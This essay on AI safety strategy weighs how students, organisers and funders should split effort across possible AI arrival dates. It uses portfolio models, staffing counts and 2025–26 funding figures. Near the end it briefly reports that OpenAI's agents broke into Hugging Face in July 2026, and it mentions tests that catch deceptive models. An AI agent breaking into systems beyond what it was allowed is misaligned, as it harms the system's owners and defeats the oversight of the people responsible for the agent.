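A movement can hire someone else after a mistake, but a recruit can't get back the years she spent on it. Suppose a student is two years from finishing her degree and, like some of Kairos's participants, is thinking of leaving university to enter the field sooner. Suppose also that without the degree she would do half as much useful work each year. If AI arrives in two years, leaving gives the movement the equivalent of one year of her work with the degree, and staying gives it none. If AI arrives in fifteen years, leaving gives it 7.5 such years and staying gives it 13. The two choices produce equal work if AI arrives in four years.

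This calculation alone doesn't show that she should stay, because work in a neglected early scenario may be worth several times as much as later work. But it does show that preparing too early, which harms the movement less than preparing too late, can be the worse mistake for her. If 2030 passes and funders lose interest, she will be looking for a job outside AI safety, without a degree, at the same time as everyone else who made the same bet. Organisers who urge students to leave should tell them about this risk. A student who takes a leave of absence, as Hobbhahn did from his PhD, keeps most of the benefit of an early start and can still go back.

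Young recruits can also lose years by aiming at jobs they can't yet do. A graduate who believes that only the next two years matter may repeatedly apply for research posts that require experience, when two years in an ordinary engineering or government job would have qualified her. Elmore has seen people with good projects make a similar mistake. They abandon work that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which is usually worse. They assume that a project counts only if it finishes before their median date, although it could do some good along the way and more if AI comes later than they expect.

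Fear adds to these losses. Kokotajlo described himself in November as "scared, sad, and angry", and newcomers who take his forecast seriously may feel the same, with less experience to steady them. People who think there is only a year left can work every weekend until it ends. If the year passes and the forecast moves again, those who burned out will be gone when the movement most needs experienced staff.

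Cotton-Barratt thought fear of regret kept people from preparing for early AI. Ord now sees the opposite effect, with people afraid to spend years on a book or an institution that AI then makes pointless. He told Wiblin that feeling like a "chump" afterwards isn't the same as having made the wrong decision. That is sound advice for someone with savings and a degree to fall back on. For a twenty-year-old with neither, part of the regret reflects a real loss, which she can reasonably weigh when deciding.

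## How should uncertainty about dates become a portfolio?

A movement has hundreds of people and dozens of budgets, so it can prepare for several dates at once, while a student can't easily divide one career between 2029 and 2041. One group's wrong guess need not undo another's work. Its leaders and funders still have to decide how much effort each date should get.

### Why the median year is a poor target

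Planning only for the median year of a forecast, as many people do, can mean preparing for the wrong period. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, which falls in the next US presidential term. He gave that term a 35% chance, more than any other, so by his estimate a movement that prepared only for that term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

The median also doesn't show the shape of a forecast. Suppose a funder gives even odds to 2028 and 2045 and rules out every other year. Any year between them is then a median, including 2036. A training programme timed for 2036 would produce graduates eight years too late for 2028, and by 2045 what they had learned about companies and laws would be nine years out of date.

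Real forecasts are smoother than that, but most have a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's gave a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

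### Broad timelines and a hedge towards early dates

Ord advises holding broad timelines, meaning a distribution that gives real weight to both early and late arrival. First, smart and informed people from different fields, with different evidence, disagree about the dates. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that hardly any of these people see things more clearly than he does. Second, the experts' forecasts are themselves wide. Ord compares three from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal, and he thinks averaging them is a reasonable approach.

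Averaging forecasts works best when they are independent. Greenblatt says he usually publishes numbers close to his own view, before adjusting for other people's, so that forecasters don't copy one another. The adjustment makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raises his probability of very early arrival. A funder who weighted Ord's and Greenblatt's published odds of 20% and 50% equally would put 35% on the next five years. This average is rough because the two forecasters define the milestone differently.

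A wide range of plausible dates doesn't by itself determine what to do, and Ord expects officials to misuse it. A minister may hear that experts find both early and late arrival credible, and choose whichever suits him. Ord compares this with a mayor who learns that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't. Another minister may wait for the experts to agree. Ord thinks they probably won't until AI's arrival is imminent, when governments will have time only for crude responses.

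Ord recommends hedging instead, which means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more. He is less sure about people who already work on AI safety, because they may have gone past hedging and be betting on an early date. Someone who is hedging still funds some projects that need ten years. Ord gives no figure for how large the hedge should be.

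### Levin's weights

In Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin offers a way to calculate a portfolio. He starts by replacing the date when AI becomes transformative with the dates when people will make the most important decisions about it. Some of those decisions come before AI becomes transformative, and companies and governments have probably made a few already. Others come afterward, such as how to use AI's new abilities if humanity survives.

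Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by September 2028, but in conversation with Levin he put only about 15% of "decision importance" on the period before 2029. Levin multiplies each period's importance by his estimate of its leverage, which is highest for early dates, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
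|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Importance × leverage | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13 |
| Share of the total | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

Levin tests this on a student who could start a master's degree in public policy in January 2027 and finish in December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year than going straight into an entry-level job would. After 2036 it would make no difference, because employers would look at the rest of her record.

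If the student plans for a median arrival date at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. The two options tie, because five years at 1.4 times the effect equals seven. When Levin replaces the median with a full distribution of arrival dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead. The next table shows the calculations for the tie and Levin's later steps. In its last two rows, the student earns a period's points if she works throughout it, and 1.4 times as many if she has the degree.

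| What she counts | Job now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Working years before the median date | 7 | 7 |
| Decision importance, to 2036 | 60 | 63 |
| Importance adjusted for leverage, to 2036 | 87 | 60 |

By decision importance alone, the degree is the better choice because 2029 to 2036 matter more than the two years she would miss. Once she also accounts for leverage, those two years are worth 44 points and the degree gains her only 17 points.

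The degree is the worse choice if the early multiplier exceeds 1.2, so it hardly matters whether the right figure is 2 or 3. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worth taking. But Levin assumes that she would be as useful in her first two years at work as in later ones. If she would be less than 40% as useful while she learned the job, the degree would be the better choice. That is quite possible for someone whose first job is taking notes in meetings, but much less likely for someone who already has experience in government.

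Levin adapted the multipliers from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and he thinks the reasons for higher and lower figures are about equally good. The importance figures are one person's rough judgement. Levin also says some people should still get a master's, though he probably won't go back to finish his own.

Levin's figures are for the value of an extra person's work, so a funder shouldn't treat the 44% as a budget share. Early work has high leverage partly because few people will do it, and that leverage would fall if half the field moved to preparing for 2028. The method suits one student choosing between two jobs, but a funder with a large share of the field's money needs a method in which the value of work falls as more people do it.

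### Five hundred people and two possible dates

A 2023 thought experiment shows the simplest case. A planner directs 500 people, the only ones who will ever work on AI safety. She thinks AI will arrive in either 10 or 20 years, with even odds, and wants to put equal effort into preparing for each date.

To give both dates the same total effort, she has to put all 500 people on the early date for the first ten years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, everyone will spend the next ten years preparing for the later date, and each date will have received 5,000 person-years. If she instead assigned 250 people to each date for the first ten years, the later date would end up with 7,500 person-years and the early one with 2,500.

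The share of her people she needs on the early date to make the totals equal depends on the gap between the dates. If they were 5 and 20 years away, even putting everyone on the early date would give it 2,500 person-years, against 7,500 for the later date. If they were 15 and 20 years away, she would need only two-thirds of her people on the early date for the first 15 years.

This result assumes that the planner's 500 people never recruit anyone, so an hour spent on the later date today is worth no more than an hour spent on it in 2040. Under that assumption, the result seems to justify doing all the urgent work now and leaving the rest for later, if we survive that long. But movement-builders think they can make an hour today worth more than an hour in 2040 by recruiting people.

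### Adding growth to the planner's problem

The following extension is only an illustration and assumes logarithmic returns for each date and no transfer between them. Let *p* be the probability of the early date. The movement has *E*1 person-years available before that date and *E*2 between it and the later one. It spends *x* of the *E*1 person-years on the early date and the rest on movement-building, and each person-year of movement-building produces *m* person-years of work for the later date.

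If AI arrives early, the work that counts is *x*. If it arrives late, it is *m*(*E*1 − *x*) + *E*2. The movement should therefore choose *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

*p* × ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(*m*(*E*1 − *x*) + *E*2)

At the best split, moving one more person-year to the early date gains exactly as much there as it loses later, so

*p* / *x* = (1 − *p*) × *m* / (*m*(*E*1 − *x*) + *E*2)

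Multiplying out, the terms in *pmx* cancel. That leaves *mx* = *p*(*mE*1 + *E*2), or

*x* = *p* × (*E*1 + *E*2/*m*)

If the answer exceeds *E*1, the movement puts everything on the early date, since it has no more people to assign.

The bracket is all the work the movement could do, measured in today's person-years. A person-year after the early date counts as 1/*m*, because producing it takes 1/*m* person-years of movement-building now. The early date gets a share of this total equal to its probability, *p*. In the planner's example, *p* is one half, *m* is 1, and *E*1 and *E*2 are both 5,000, so *x* is 5,000, as before.

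For a more realistic case, suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety until an early date in 2031, so *E*1 is 5,000. If AI doesn't arrive by then, the field grows by 20% a year until 2041, so *E*2 is about 31,000. The table gives the share of the first five years' effort that should go to the early date.

| Later person-years from one of movement-building (*m*) | Ord's odds (20%) | Average (35%) | Greenblatt's odds (50%) |
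|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 57% | 81% |
| 20 | 26% | 46% | 66% |

Given Ord's odds, the movement should do movement-building for the later date only if a year of it yields more than about 1.6 years of later work. Above that threshold, the share of effort for the early date falls as the multiplier rises. Because *E*2/*m* is always positive, that share never falls below the early date's probability, 20%, which is the kind of hedge Ord recommends.

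The size of that hedge depends heavily on recruitment. In the earlier example of a hundred people, each year of recruiting brought in half an additional person for ten years of work, so *m* was 5. If each year brought in a whole additional person, *m* would be 10, and the early share on Ord's odds would drop from 45% to 32%. Raising the probability of early arrival from 20% to 28% would cancel that change. A funder who pays forecasters to refine *p* should be just as willing to pay for follow-up studies of rejected applicants, which would show how many recruits are additional.

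### What the result depends on

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from Ord's odds and a multiplier of 10.

| Change | Share for the early date |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| The field does 93,000 person-years after 2031, instead of 31,000 | 57% |
| The field does only 5,000 person-years after 2031 | 22% |
| Doubling the work does twice as much good if AI arrives early | 54% |
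| Half of the early work stays useful in 2041 | 34% |
| Each year of movement-building also yields 0.2 person-years before 2031 | 12% |
| 1,000 person-years of past work help on either date | 17% |
| The chance of success rises with the square root of effort | 1% |

If the field will be bigger in the future, that is a reason to do more for the early date now, because the later one will have plenty of help. Funders who expect a lot of new money should put more into the early date than those who expect the movement to shrink. The row where extra work does twice as much good could describe an early scenario that is more dangerous but still open to influence. If extra work did only half as much good there, the early date's share would be 18%.

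The last three rows break the rule that the early date never gets less than its probability. Movement-building often helps even if the early date is right. An experienced engineer who changes jobs in 2027 can do four years' work before 2031, so organisers should count recruiting her as work for the early date when they divide their budgets. The programmes that compete with urgent work are mainly those for students and schoolchildren.

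Past work matters because the formula counts only new effort, and under logarithmic returns the first few person-years on an untouched problem add enormous value. If researchers have already done 3,000 person-years of work that would help in 2031, the model allocates no new effort to the early date under Ord's odds, even with a multiplier of 5. Under Greenblatt's odds and a multiplier of 10, it still allocates 54%. Nobody knows how much past work would help, so Ord's odds don't establish a secure minimum share for the early date.

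With square-root returns, extra work loses its value more slowly, so the movement does best by putting nearly everything wherever a person-year produces the most work. If one year of recruitment produces ten years of work, that means recruitment. With a multiplier of 1, the early share would rise to 42%. Logarithmic returns suit problems of unknown difficulty, so a planner who doesn't know how hard alignment is has more reason to trust the first table than the 1% early share.

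The model also has only two dates, and nobody directs the whole field. The model is most useful for finding out which disagreements matter. If two funders both accept a multiplier of 2, it makes little difference whether Ord or Greenblatt is right, since the early share is either 82% or 100%. With a multiplier of 10, the same disagreement determines whether most of the field should work on the early date or the later one.

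### Who should prepare for which date

A movement that wants 45% of its effort on the early date shouldn't ask each member to spend 45% of their time on it. Suppose an experienced adviser can do 6 units of useful work a year for the early date or 4 for the later one, and a student can do 1 or 4. If both split their time equally, they produce 3.5 units for the early date and 4 for the later one. If the adviser takes the early date and the student the later one, they produce 6 and 4. The movement gains 2.5 units for the early date and loses none for the later one, even if both people have the same forecast.

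Delaney recommends dividing timelines among people by age and position, and also sorts kinds of work by when they matter. Policy inside AI companies can matter very soon. American government policy matters on nearly any timeline, while policy in China and in middle powers matters more if AI takes longer.

Age is a rough guide because it correlates with experience, but other things can outweigh it. A 24-year-old who already works on security at an AI company is better placed for 2028 than a 45-year-old professor who would need two years to move into the field. Someone who can't yet work in the country where companies are building the most advanced AI may need several years to get permission, which favours planning for later dates or doing policy work at home. Contacts also matter, because an organiser who knows twenty congressional staff can be useful this month, while one who knows twenty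 gifted students may be more useful in 2035.

A reader of Delaney's essay suggested making a grid with kinds of work as rows and periods as columns, and rating the leverage in each cell as high, medium or low. Funders could use it to find activities that do well in every period, which would especially appeal to someone with very broad timelines. But such work is only the better choice if it produces more than a mix of specialists would. Suppose two specialists, one for each date, each produce 7 units for their own date and nothing for the other. Two generalists who each produce 4 units for each date do better, with a total of 8 per date, but two who each produce 3 do worse, with 6. Cotton-Barratt leaned toward specialists in 2015, when he suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late scenarios as an alternative to one strategy that handled both well.

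If a career adviser gives every student the same cautious compromise, such as a two-year degree and then a policy job, the whole group will enter the field at about the same time. She would do better to send the few who are nearly ready straight into jobs and encourage the rest to get longer training.

The best choice for each person also depends on what others are doing. Suppose the right share of people working on the early date is 45%, but 600 of the field's 1,000 people work on it. A funder who can pay for 50 more people should put all 50 on the later date, which brings the early share down to 57%. If she gave 45% of her money to early work to match the ideal, she would barely reduce the imbalance. Ten funders might notice the same gap and each fill it, so they need to tell one another what they plan to fund.

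One funder's choices can outweigh the rest. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Such a large funder has to think like the planner, because its own grants change how neglected the work for each date is. A small donor can take that neglect as given and look for what the large funder has missed.

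### How much money to hold back

People and money need different plans because labour can't be stored. Dickens made this point in the discussion of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. A donor who doesn't spend this year can spend more next year, but a researcher can't recover a year of lost work. People can carry effort forward only by training others or earning money. The planner's problem is therefore mainly about people, since funders can also keep a reserve.

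The best argument for a reserve is that a funder may get a late warning. Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm" to their spending model, when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can quickly spend some of the remaining money. Compared with no alarm, the model's measure of success rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of the money over the last six months, and by 56% if the funder could spend 20% over the last year. They concluded that funders need both a reliable way to recognise that AGI is close and a plan for what to do then.

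The alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it went off, which Cook and Corlouer thought might surprise people. Holding a reserve therefore doesn't justify spending little now. There is little reason to trust the exact percentages, though. A commenter on their post noticed that in every result the heaviest spending began only after the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and wondered whether that was a reason to reject the model.

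In the model, money can buy research within months. In reality, most good researchers will already have jobs when the alarm comes, and new ones will need a year or more of training. The reserve will do the most good if the funder arranges its use in advance, for example by agreeing with existing organisations which staff they would move and what computing power they would rent. A reasonable size for the reserve is the amount those organisations could spend well in one year on top of their normal budgets.

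The much larger reserve that MacAskill and Davidson favour in their conversation for Forethought makes sense only if donors can still use money effectively after AGI arrives. If they plan to spend it on AI labour, that labour must be cheap, reliable and available to outsiders. Manifund replies that useful projects take calendar time and that opportunities such as elections have fixed dates. Candidates and parties will spend about $20 billion on the 2026 election and probably much more on the 2028 one. A donor who wants to influence who governs during an intelligence explosion has to spend before the relevant election.

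Another reason to spend now is that other donors are expected to give more later. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes this case with an example from global health. Coefficient Giving had committed $175 million for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell in 2026, then raised that to $1 billion, partly because it expected much larger donations in the coming years. If the value of a dollar falls in proportion to what everyone spends that year, a donor who waits while the field's spending triples needs to triple her money to break even. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments have nearly tripled in a year.

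*We need unhobbled donors* adds that new donors may not be ready to give large sums by 2028 or 2029. If AI arrives then, only existing donors will have been able to help, so for them giving too early is a small mistake compared with giving too late. This argument is strongest for donors who could give this year without first setting up a foundation.

Donors also have to decide where to keep a reserve. Taylor and MacAskill point out in a note for Forethought that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI arrives early, because in later scenarios a crash could ruin the companies or rivals could overtake them. They also expect that if AI research is automated by 2027, the AI safety community will be rich but unable to spend most of its money well. A donor who keeps everything in AI shares will therefore have the most money when there is least time to spend it, and may have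 little when she has years to build organisations. Money meant for 2035 should be spread across other investments.

### Signals for changing the mix

A portfolio based on today's forecasts will soon be out of date, and people are bad at revising plans during a scare. Movement-builders can reduce the risk of panic by agreeing in advance what evidence would change the mix, who will judge it and how much money to move. The planner's formula helps because each piece of evidence changes one of its quantities.

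| Signal | What it changes | Where new effort should go |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments at several companies find that AI is greatly speeding up research | Early arrival is more likely | Early date |
| Repeat assessments find the speed-up shrinking | Early arrival is less likely | Later dates |
| Governments enforce a limit on training powerful models | Early arrival is less likely | Later dates, and keeping the limit in force |
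| Follow-up studies find that most recruits would have joined anyway | Recruitment yields less | Direct work for the early date |
| Governments promise large budgets for the 2030s | The later date will get more help | Early date |
| Donors or staff leave the field in large numbers | The later date will get less help | Rebuilding the movement |

When the planner's early date passes without transformative AI, a new early date takes its place, so she shouldn't move everyone to distant scenarios just because the first one passed. Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term and a 35% chance of arriving in the next. If this term ends without it and nothing else changes his mind, the next term's chance rises to 35/72, or 49%. On Ord's forecast, the chance of arrival within five years is 20% today. If 2031 passes without it, the chance for the five years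 after that will be about 26%.

If forecasts move later because progress has slowed, they may also become less certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the AI Futures Project's forecast, a member of the group said he expected it to narrow on average, but thought signs of slower progress could widen it by spreading the remaining probability over more years. A movement that sees AI progress slowing should therefore add projects for several later dates instead of moving its whole plan from 2030 to 2036.

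Forecasters revise their dates in both directions, as the AI Futures Project stressed in its April update. Kokotajlo's median moved later between early 2024 and the start of 2026, then earlier again. A funder who followed every move would have started ten-year projects and cancelled them a few months later. She can avoid that by reviewing her portfolio twice a year on fixed dates and applying the result only to new grants. Fixed dates are safer than waiting for the next forecast, since the AI Futures Project's second update of 2026 was late because the group was busy with other work.

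In the example of a hundred people, preparing too late lost nearly three times as many doublings of work as preparing too early. A funder could therefore act on a single review that shows a large move towards early arrival, but wait for a second review to confirm a move towards late arrival. With a multiplier of 10, the early share changes by 16 percentage points for every 10-point change in the probability, so a funder could reasonably ignore changes of two or three points.

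Even a prompt decision takes time to carry out. Suppose a funder gives three-year grants, a third of which end each year, and spends 32% of her budget on early-date work. She raises her probability of early arrival from 20% to 35%, and with a multiplier of 10 the early-date share should rise to 57%. If she honors her existing grants and moves the money from every later-date grant to early-date work as it ends, she will need about thirteen months to reach that share. A funder who wants to react faster has to leave part of each year's budget uncommitted or make some grants shorter.

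## Is the field now weighted too far towards short timelines?

A funder can't correct the field's mix of short- and long-timeline work without knowing what it is. Ord suspects that people who work on AI safety have gone past hedging and are betting on short timelines, but he isn't sure, because the whole portfolio is hard to see. Delaney has suggested that somebody analyse how much effort goes to each timeline. For now, the evidence consists of counts of people and money, sorted by subject rather than timeline, and organisations' announced plans.

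### What people work on

In September 2025, McAleese counted about 620 people at 68 technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations that work on policy, advocacy and related research. The technical group has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, while the other group grew much faster after about 2023. Adding up his entries by subject gives a rough idea of which timelines people in the field have in mind.

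| Kind of work | Full-time staff | When it would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Studying, testing or controlling today's kinds of AI model | 309 | Early arrival |
| Campaigns to halt or limit advanced AI | 35 | Must succeed early |
| Organisations based in China | 45 | Late arrival |
| Agent foundations and other alignment theory | 12 | Late arrival |

The first row covers research on language models, tests for dangerous abilities, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). It has about 26 times as many people as the last row. Most of the other people on his lists do policy work or mixed research that could suit almost any timeline.

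Several organisations appear on both lists. MIRI, which worked for two decades on the theory of aligning superintelligence, is listed as a ten-person research group that closed in 2024 and as a new five-person advocacy group.

The individual numbers are unreliable. McAleese found the organisations with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. A member of the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on transformative AI. Errors like these could double or halve the number in a row, but they wouldn't close a gap of 26 to 1.

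A bigger problem is that a research topic doesn't show which timelines the researcher is planning for. Someone who tests language models in 2026 may expect to use the same skills on different systems in 2036. The table therefore probably makes the field look more committed to short timelines than it is. It also leaves out most movement-building, including BlueDot and Kairos, though it does list MATS.

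### Where the money goes

Spending on AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people working on it. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates what each large funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
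| OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |

Many of these figures are guesses from public information, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. The compiler reached Longview's figure by doubling its growth in the first half of the year. Coefficient Giving says it spent $351 million on technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, but doesn't say how much of that went to field-building. Even if the 2026 total is a third too high, spending will still have more than doubled in a year. McAleese's count grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025.

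Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from about 74% to 56% on these estimates. That should make the field less dependent on one foundation's view of timelines, though the foundation also advises dozens of other AI safety funders.

The largest grants that Coefficient Giving described in September do not clearly favour short or long timelines. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. A first grant of $10 million will help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Funders often renew grants, so the two- and three-year terms are only weak evidence that Coefficient Giving expects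 advanced AI soon.

Much more money could come from people who own shares in AI companies. OpenAI let current and former staff donate vested shares in late 2025, after a delay of about 18 months, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Anthropic's owners have far more to give. In February, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described the company's first large share sale for staff. Anthropic was worth $380 billion then and $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November.

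Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. If the founders gave away 1% of their pledge each year and all of it went to AI safety, that would add about $1.1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget for 2026.

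That comparison is generous, because donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, the share price could fall as fast as it rose, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. The timing also favours later scenarios. A gift made in late 2027 can't do much to prepare for AI research becoming fully automated that year, but it could pay for ten years of preparation if that happens in 2038.

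### Which organisations changed course

80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AGI in 2025, partly because it thought AGI could arrive by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A reader objected to its use of a Metaculus forecast as evidence, because a system could meet the forecast question's criteria without completing a task that takes days or weeks. A staff member agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said they had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

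An organisation can concentrate on AI without telling everyone to plan for the same year. In an 80,000 Hours podcast hosted by Qureshi (2026), the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau. He argued that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage, so they needn't both plan for the earliest date. 80,000 Hours has therefore changed the subject of its advice more than the dates it tells people to plan for.

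Coefficient Giving moved further towards short timelines. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team there that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams work on particular themes and spread their bets across possible arrival dates. The head of the foundation's AI and biosecurity work explained its faster spending by citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI that writes software on its own, the companies' revenue growth, and personal experience of using AI every day. But they also said that most of the foundation's work would be worth doing even under long timelines, and that there is reason to hurry on any forecast because organisations need calendar time to hire and plan before a wave of new donations arrives.

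The foundation's methods have changed too. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post from May 2026, a team leader there said that as timelines shortened, the team had moved towards choosing the projects it wanted and finding founders for them. It had closed an open call for proposals to free up staff time. Its wish list included a scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors, which could be useful within a year or two. In September the foundation launched Project Tailwind to find more founders. It had previously said that many staff at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

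Headhunting gets experienced people into urgent work quickly, but it narrows the range of ideas. A funder who chooses a project before looking for someone to run it will rarely come across a researcher with an unusual ten-year plan, who might have answered an open call. Coefficient Giving still offers other routes to funding, including a call, described in its *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, for projects that help society prepare for advanced AI.

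Smaller funders have also reorganised around AI. A Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. The new fund's purpose is broader than its name suggests, since its managers will also consider how to make the future go well once AI has arrived. Several funders now compete on speed. Manifund can make a grant in days, and Lightcone Commons, a new fund, plans four rounds a year. This speed is weak evidence that funders are betting on short timelines, because fast decisions help a student organiser as much as a security engineer.

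Training programmes have moved towards people who can start soon, though they still support students. BlueDot plans to increase its grants from about $400,000 to $4 million this year. Kairos supports student organisers but expects the best of them to have an impact within months, so a student programme can also be a bet on short timelines.

The discussion under the hiring post shows why a movement that recruits only experienced people may run out of them. An earlier appeal from the foundation had suggested that grantmakers needed at least six years of work experience. The team leader disagreed and named four people the team had hired straight from university or around graduate school. Within 18 months, all four had moved large sums of money and helped set strategy. But the team could hire only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers to supervise them. Somebody had to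 recruit those managers years ago, and a movement that cuts its student programmes in 2026 will have fewer experienced managers in 2034.

Another commenter pointed out that all four people in the example had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The pool of young people who can contribute that quickly may therefore be small, which would make it harder to rely on them if timelines are short.

### Too much, too little, or the wrong kind

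Ord argues that people who work on transformative AI are probably neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding research fields, writing books, earning doctorates, and rising through the ranks of a government or a large company. He wants the field to include some of these projects but doesn't ask most people to do them.

Greenblatt says most people should focus on short timelines, or at least most of the labour weighted by quality. This weighting affects whether a field counts as balanced. Suppose a field has 40 experienced people who all prepare for short timelines and 60 newcomers who split evenly between short and long ones. By headcount, 70% of the effort goes to short timelines. If an experienced person's work is worth four times a newcomer's, the share is 86%. Greenblatt could therefore be satisfied with a field in which hundreds of students prepare for 2040, as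 long as the best researchers focus on short timelines.

Levin suspects the mix is about right and isn't sure the field's effort is far from what his weights imply. He didn't measure the field, though, and his weights can't be used as budget shares. His suspicion is a reason not to assume the mix is badly wrong, but it doesn't settle whether particular slow projects need more people.

Michael Dickens, whose model of safety spending had donors save more for later, objected to Ord on different grounds. He agreed that people should hold broad timelines but did not think the field was hedging well against early AI. In his view, it puts too much into solving alignment and too little into slowing AI down. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time, so alignment research looks worse in the early scenarios it is supposed to cover.

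He also complained in a comment that people who study problems other than alignment mostly assume they have plenty of time. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) had listed those problems, including misuse, mass unemployment, the suffering of digital minds and a gradual loss of human influence.

McAleese's lists fit Dickens's claim. For each person at PauseAI, ControlAI or MIRI's advocacy group, about nine study or test today's models. But the two kinds of work overlap. METR counts as a technical organisation, yet its assessment of Anthropic did more than most campaigns to persuade forecasters that AI was speeding up. Officials at the European AI Office write and enforce rules, so they could slow a dangerous project without campaigning for a pause. A count of people whose work could slow AI should include some staff at both organisations, so the true ratio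 is probably lower than nine to one.

The evidence from funding is similar and has the same weakness. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, certification of data centres, and off-switches. The fund is the only funder in the table that the compiler expects to give less in 2026 than in 2025, although its announced range of $20 million to $40 million leaves room for a small increase. It also funds other work. Donors whose wealth is in AI company shares may be reluctant to pay for campaigns that would lower the value of those shares, and their money is the fastest-growing part of the total.

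Ord and Dickens disagree about whether the field is hedged, partly because they define hedging differently. Ord counts researchers as hedging against early AI if they work on that scenario, while Dickens asks whether their work could make a difference in time. If Dickens's test is the right one, the field could spend most of its effort on short timelines and still be badly prepared for them. Both would probably accept a smaller share of the field researching today's models, but Ord would move people to slower projects and Dickens would move them to campaigns to slow AI. A successful campaign would give the slower projects more time to finish.

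Dickens's argument is weaker if alignment research can help without fully solving the problem. A test that catches one deceptive model may gain months. Research that people can hand to AI systems may also go faster than its authors expected. And a good interpretability researcher may be a mediocre lobbyist, so moving her would lose more than it gained. His case is strongest for new recruits who haven't specialised yet and for donors, who can switch to a different kind of project without giving up specialised skills.

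Ord's case is strongest for a few projects that nobody can speed up later. Safety work at Chinese organisations is the clearest example, even if the true number of people doing it is two or three times the estimated 45. Building trust and expertise in China takes years, and Chinese developers are more likely to matter in late scenarios. Research on language models, by contrast, has plenty of staff, and AI systems will probably take over much of it. The field as a whole may be reasonably balanced and still have too few people on projects like the Chinese one.

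### What 2026 did to neglect

The case for working on short-timeline scenarios depends partly on how neglected they are, and they became less neglected in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by autumn leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slower pace. These events gave many people who had never heard of AI safety a concrete reason to care about it.

The jump in applications to SPAR is the clearest sign of this. But strong applications grew more slowly than the total, and applications don't show how many people will still be in the field in 2030.

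Experienced people remained scarce. In May, Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied, though it expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. In September, after the break-in, it still said there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time was the main limit on its own growth. The funders in the bulletin have only about 110 AI safety staff between them. The OpenAI Foundation has two such staff to handle $250 million.

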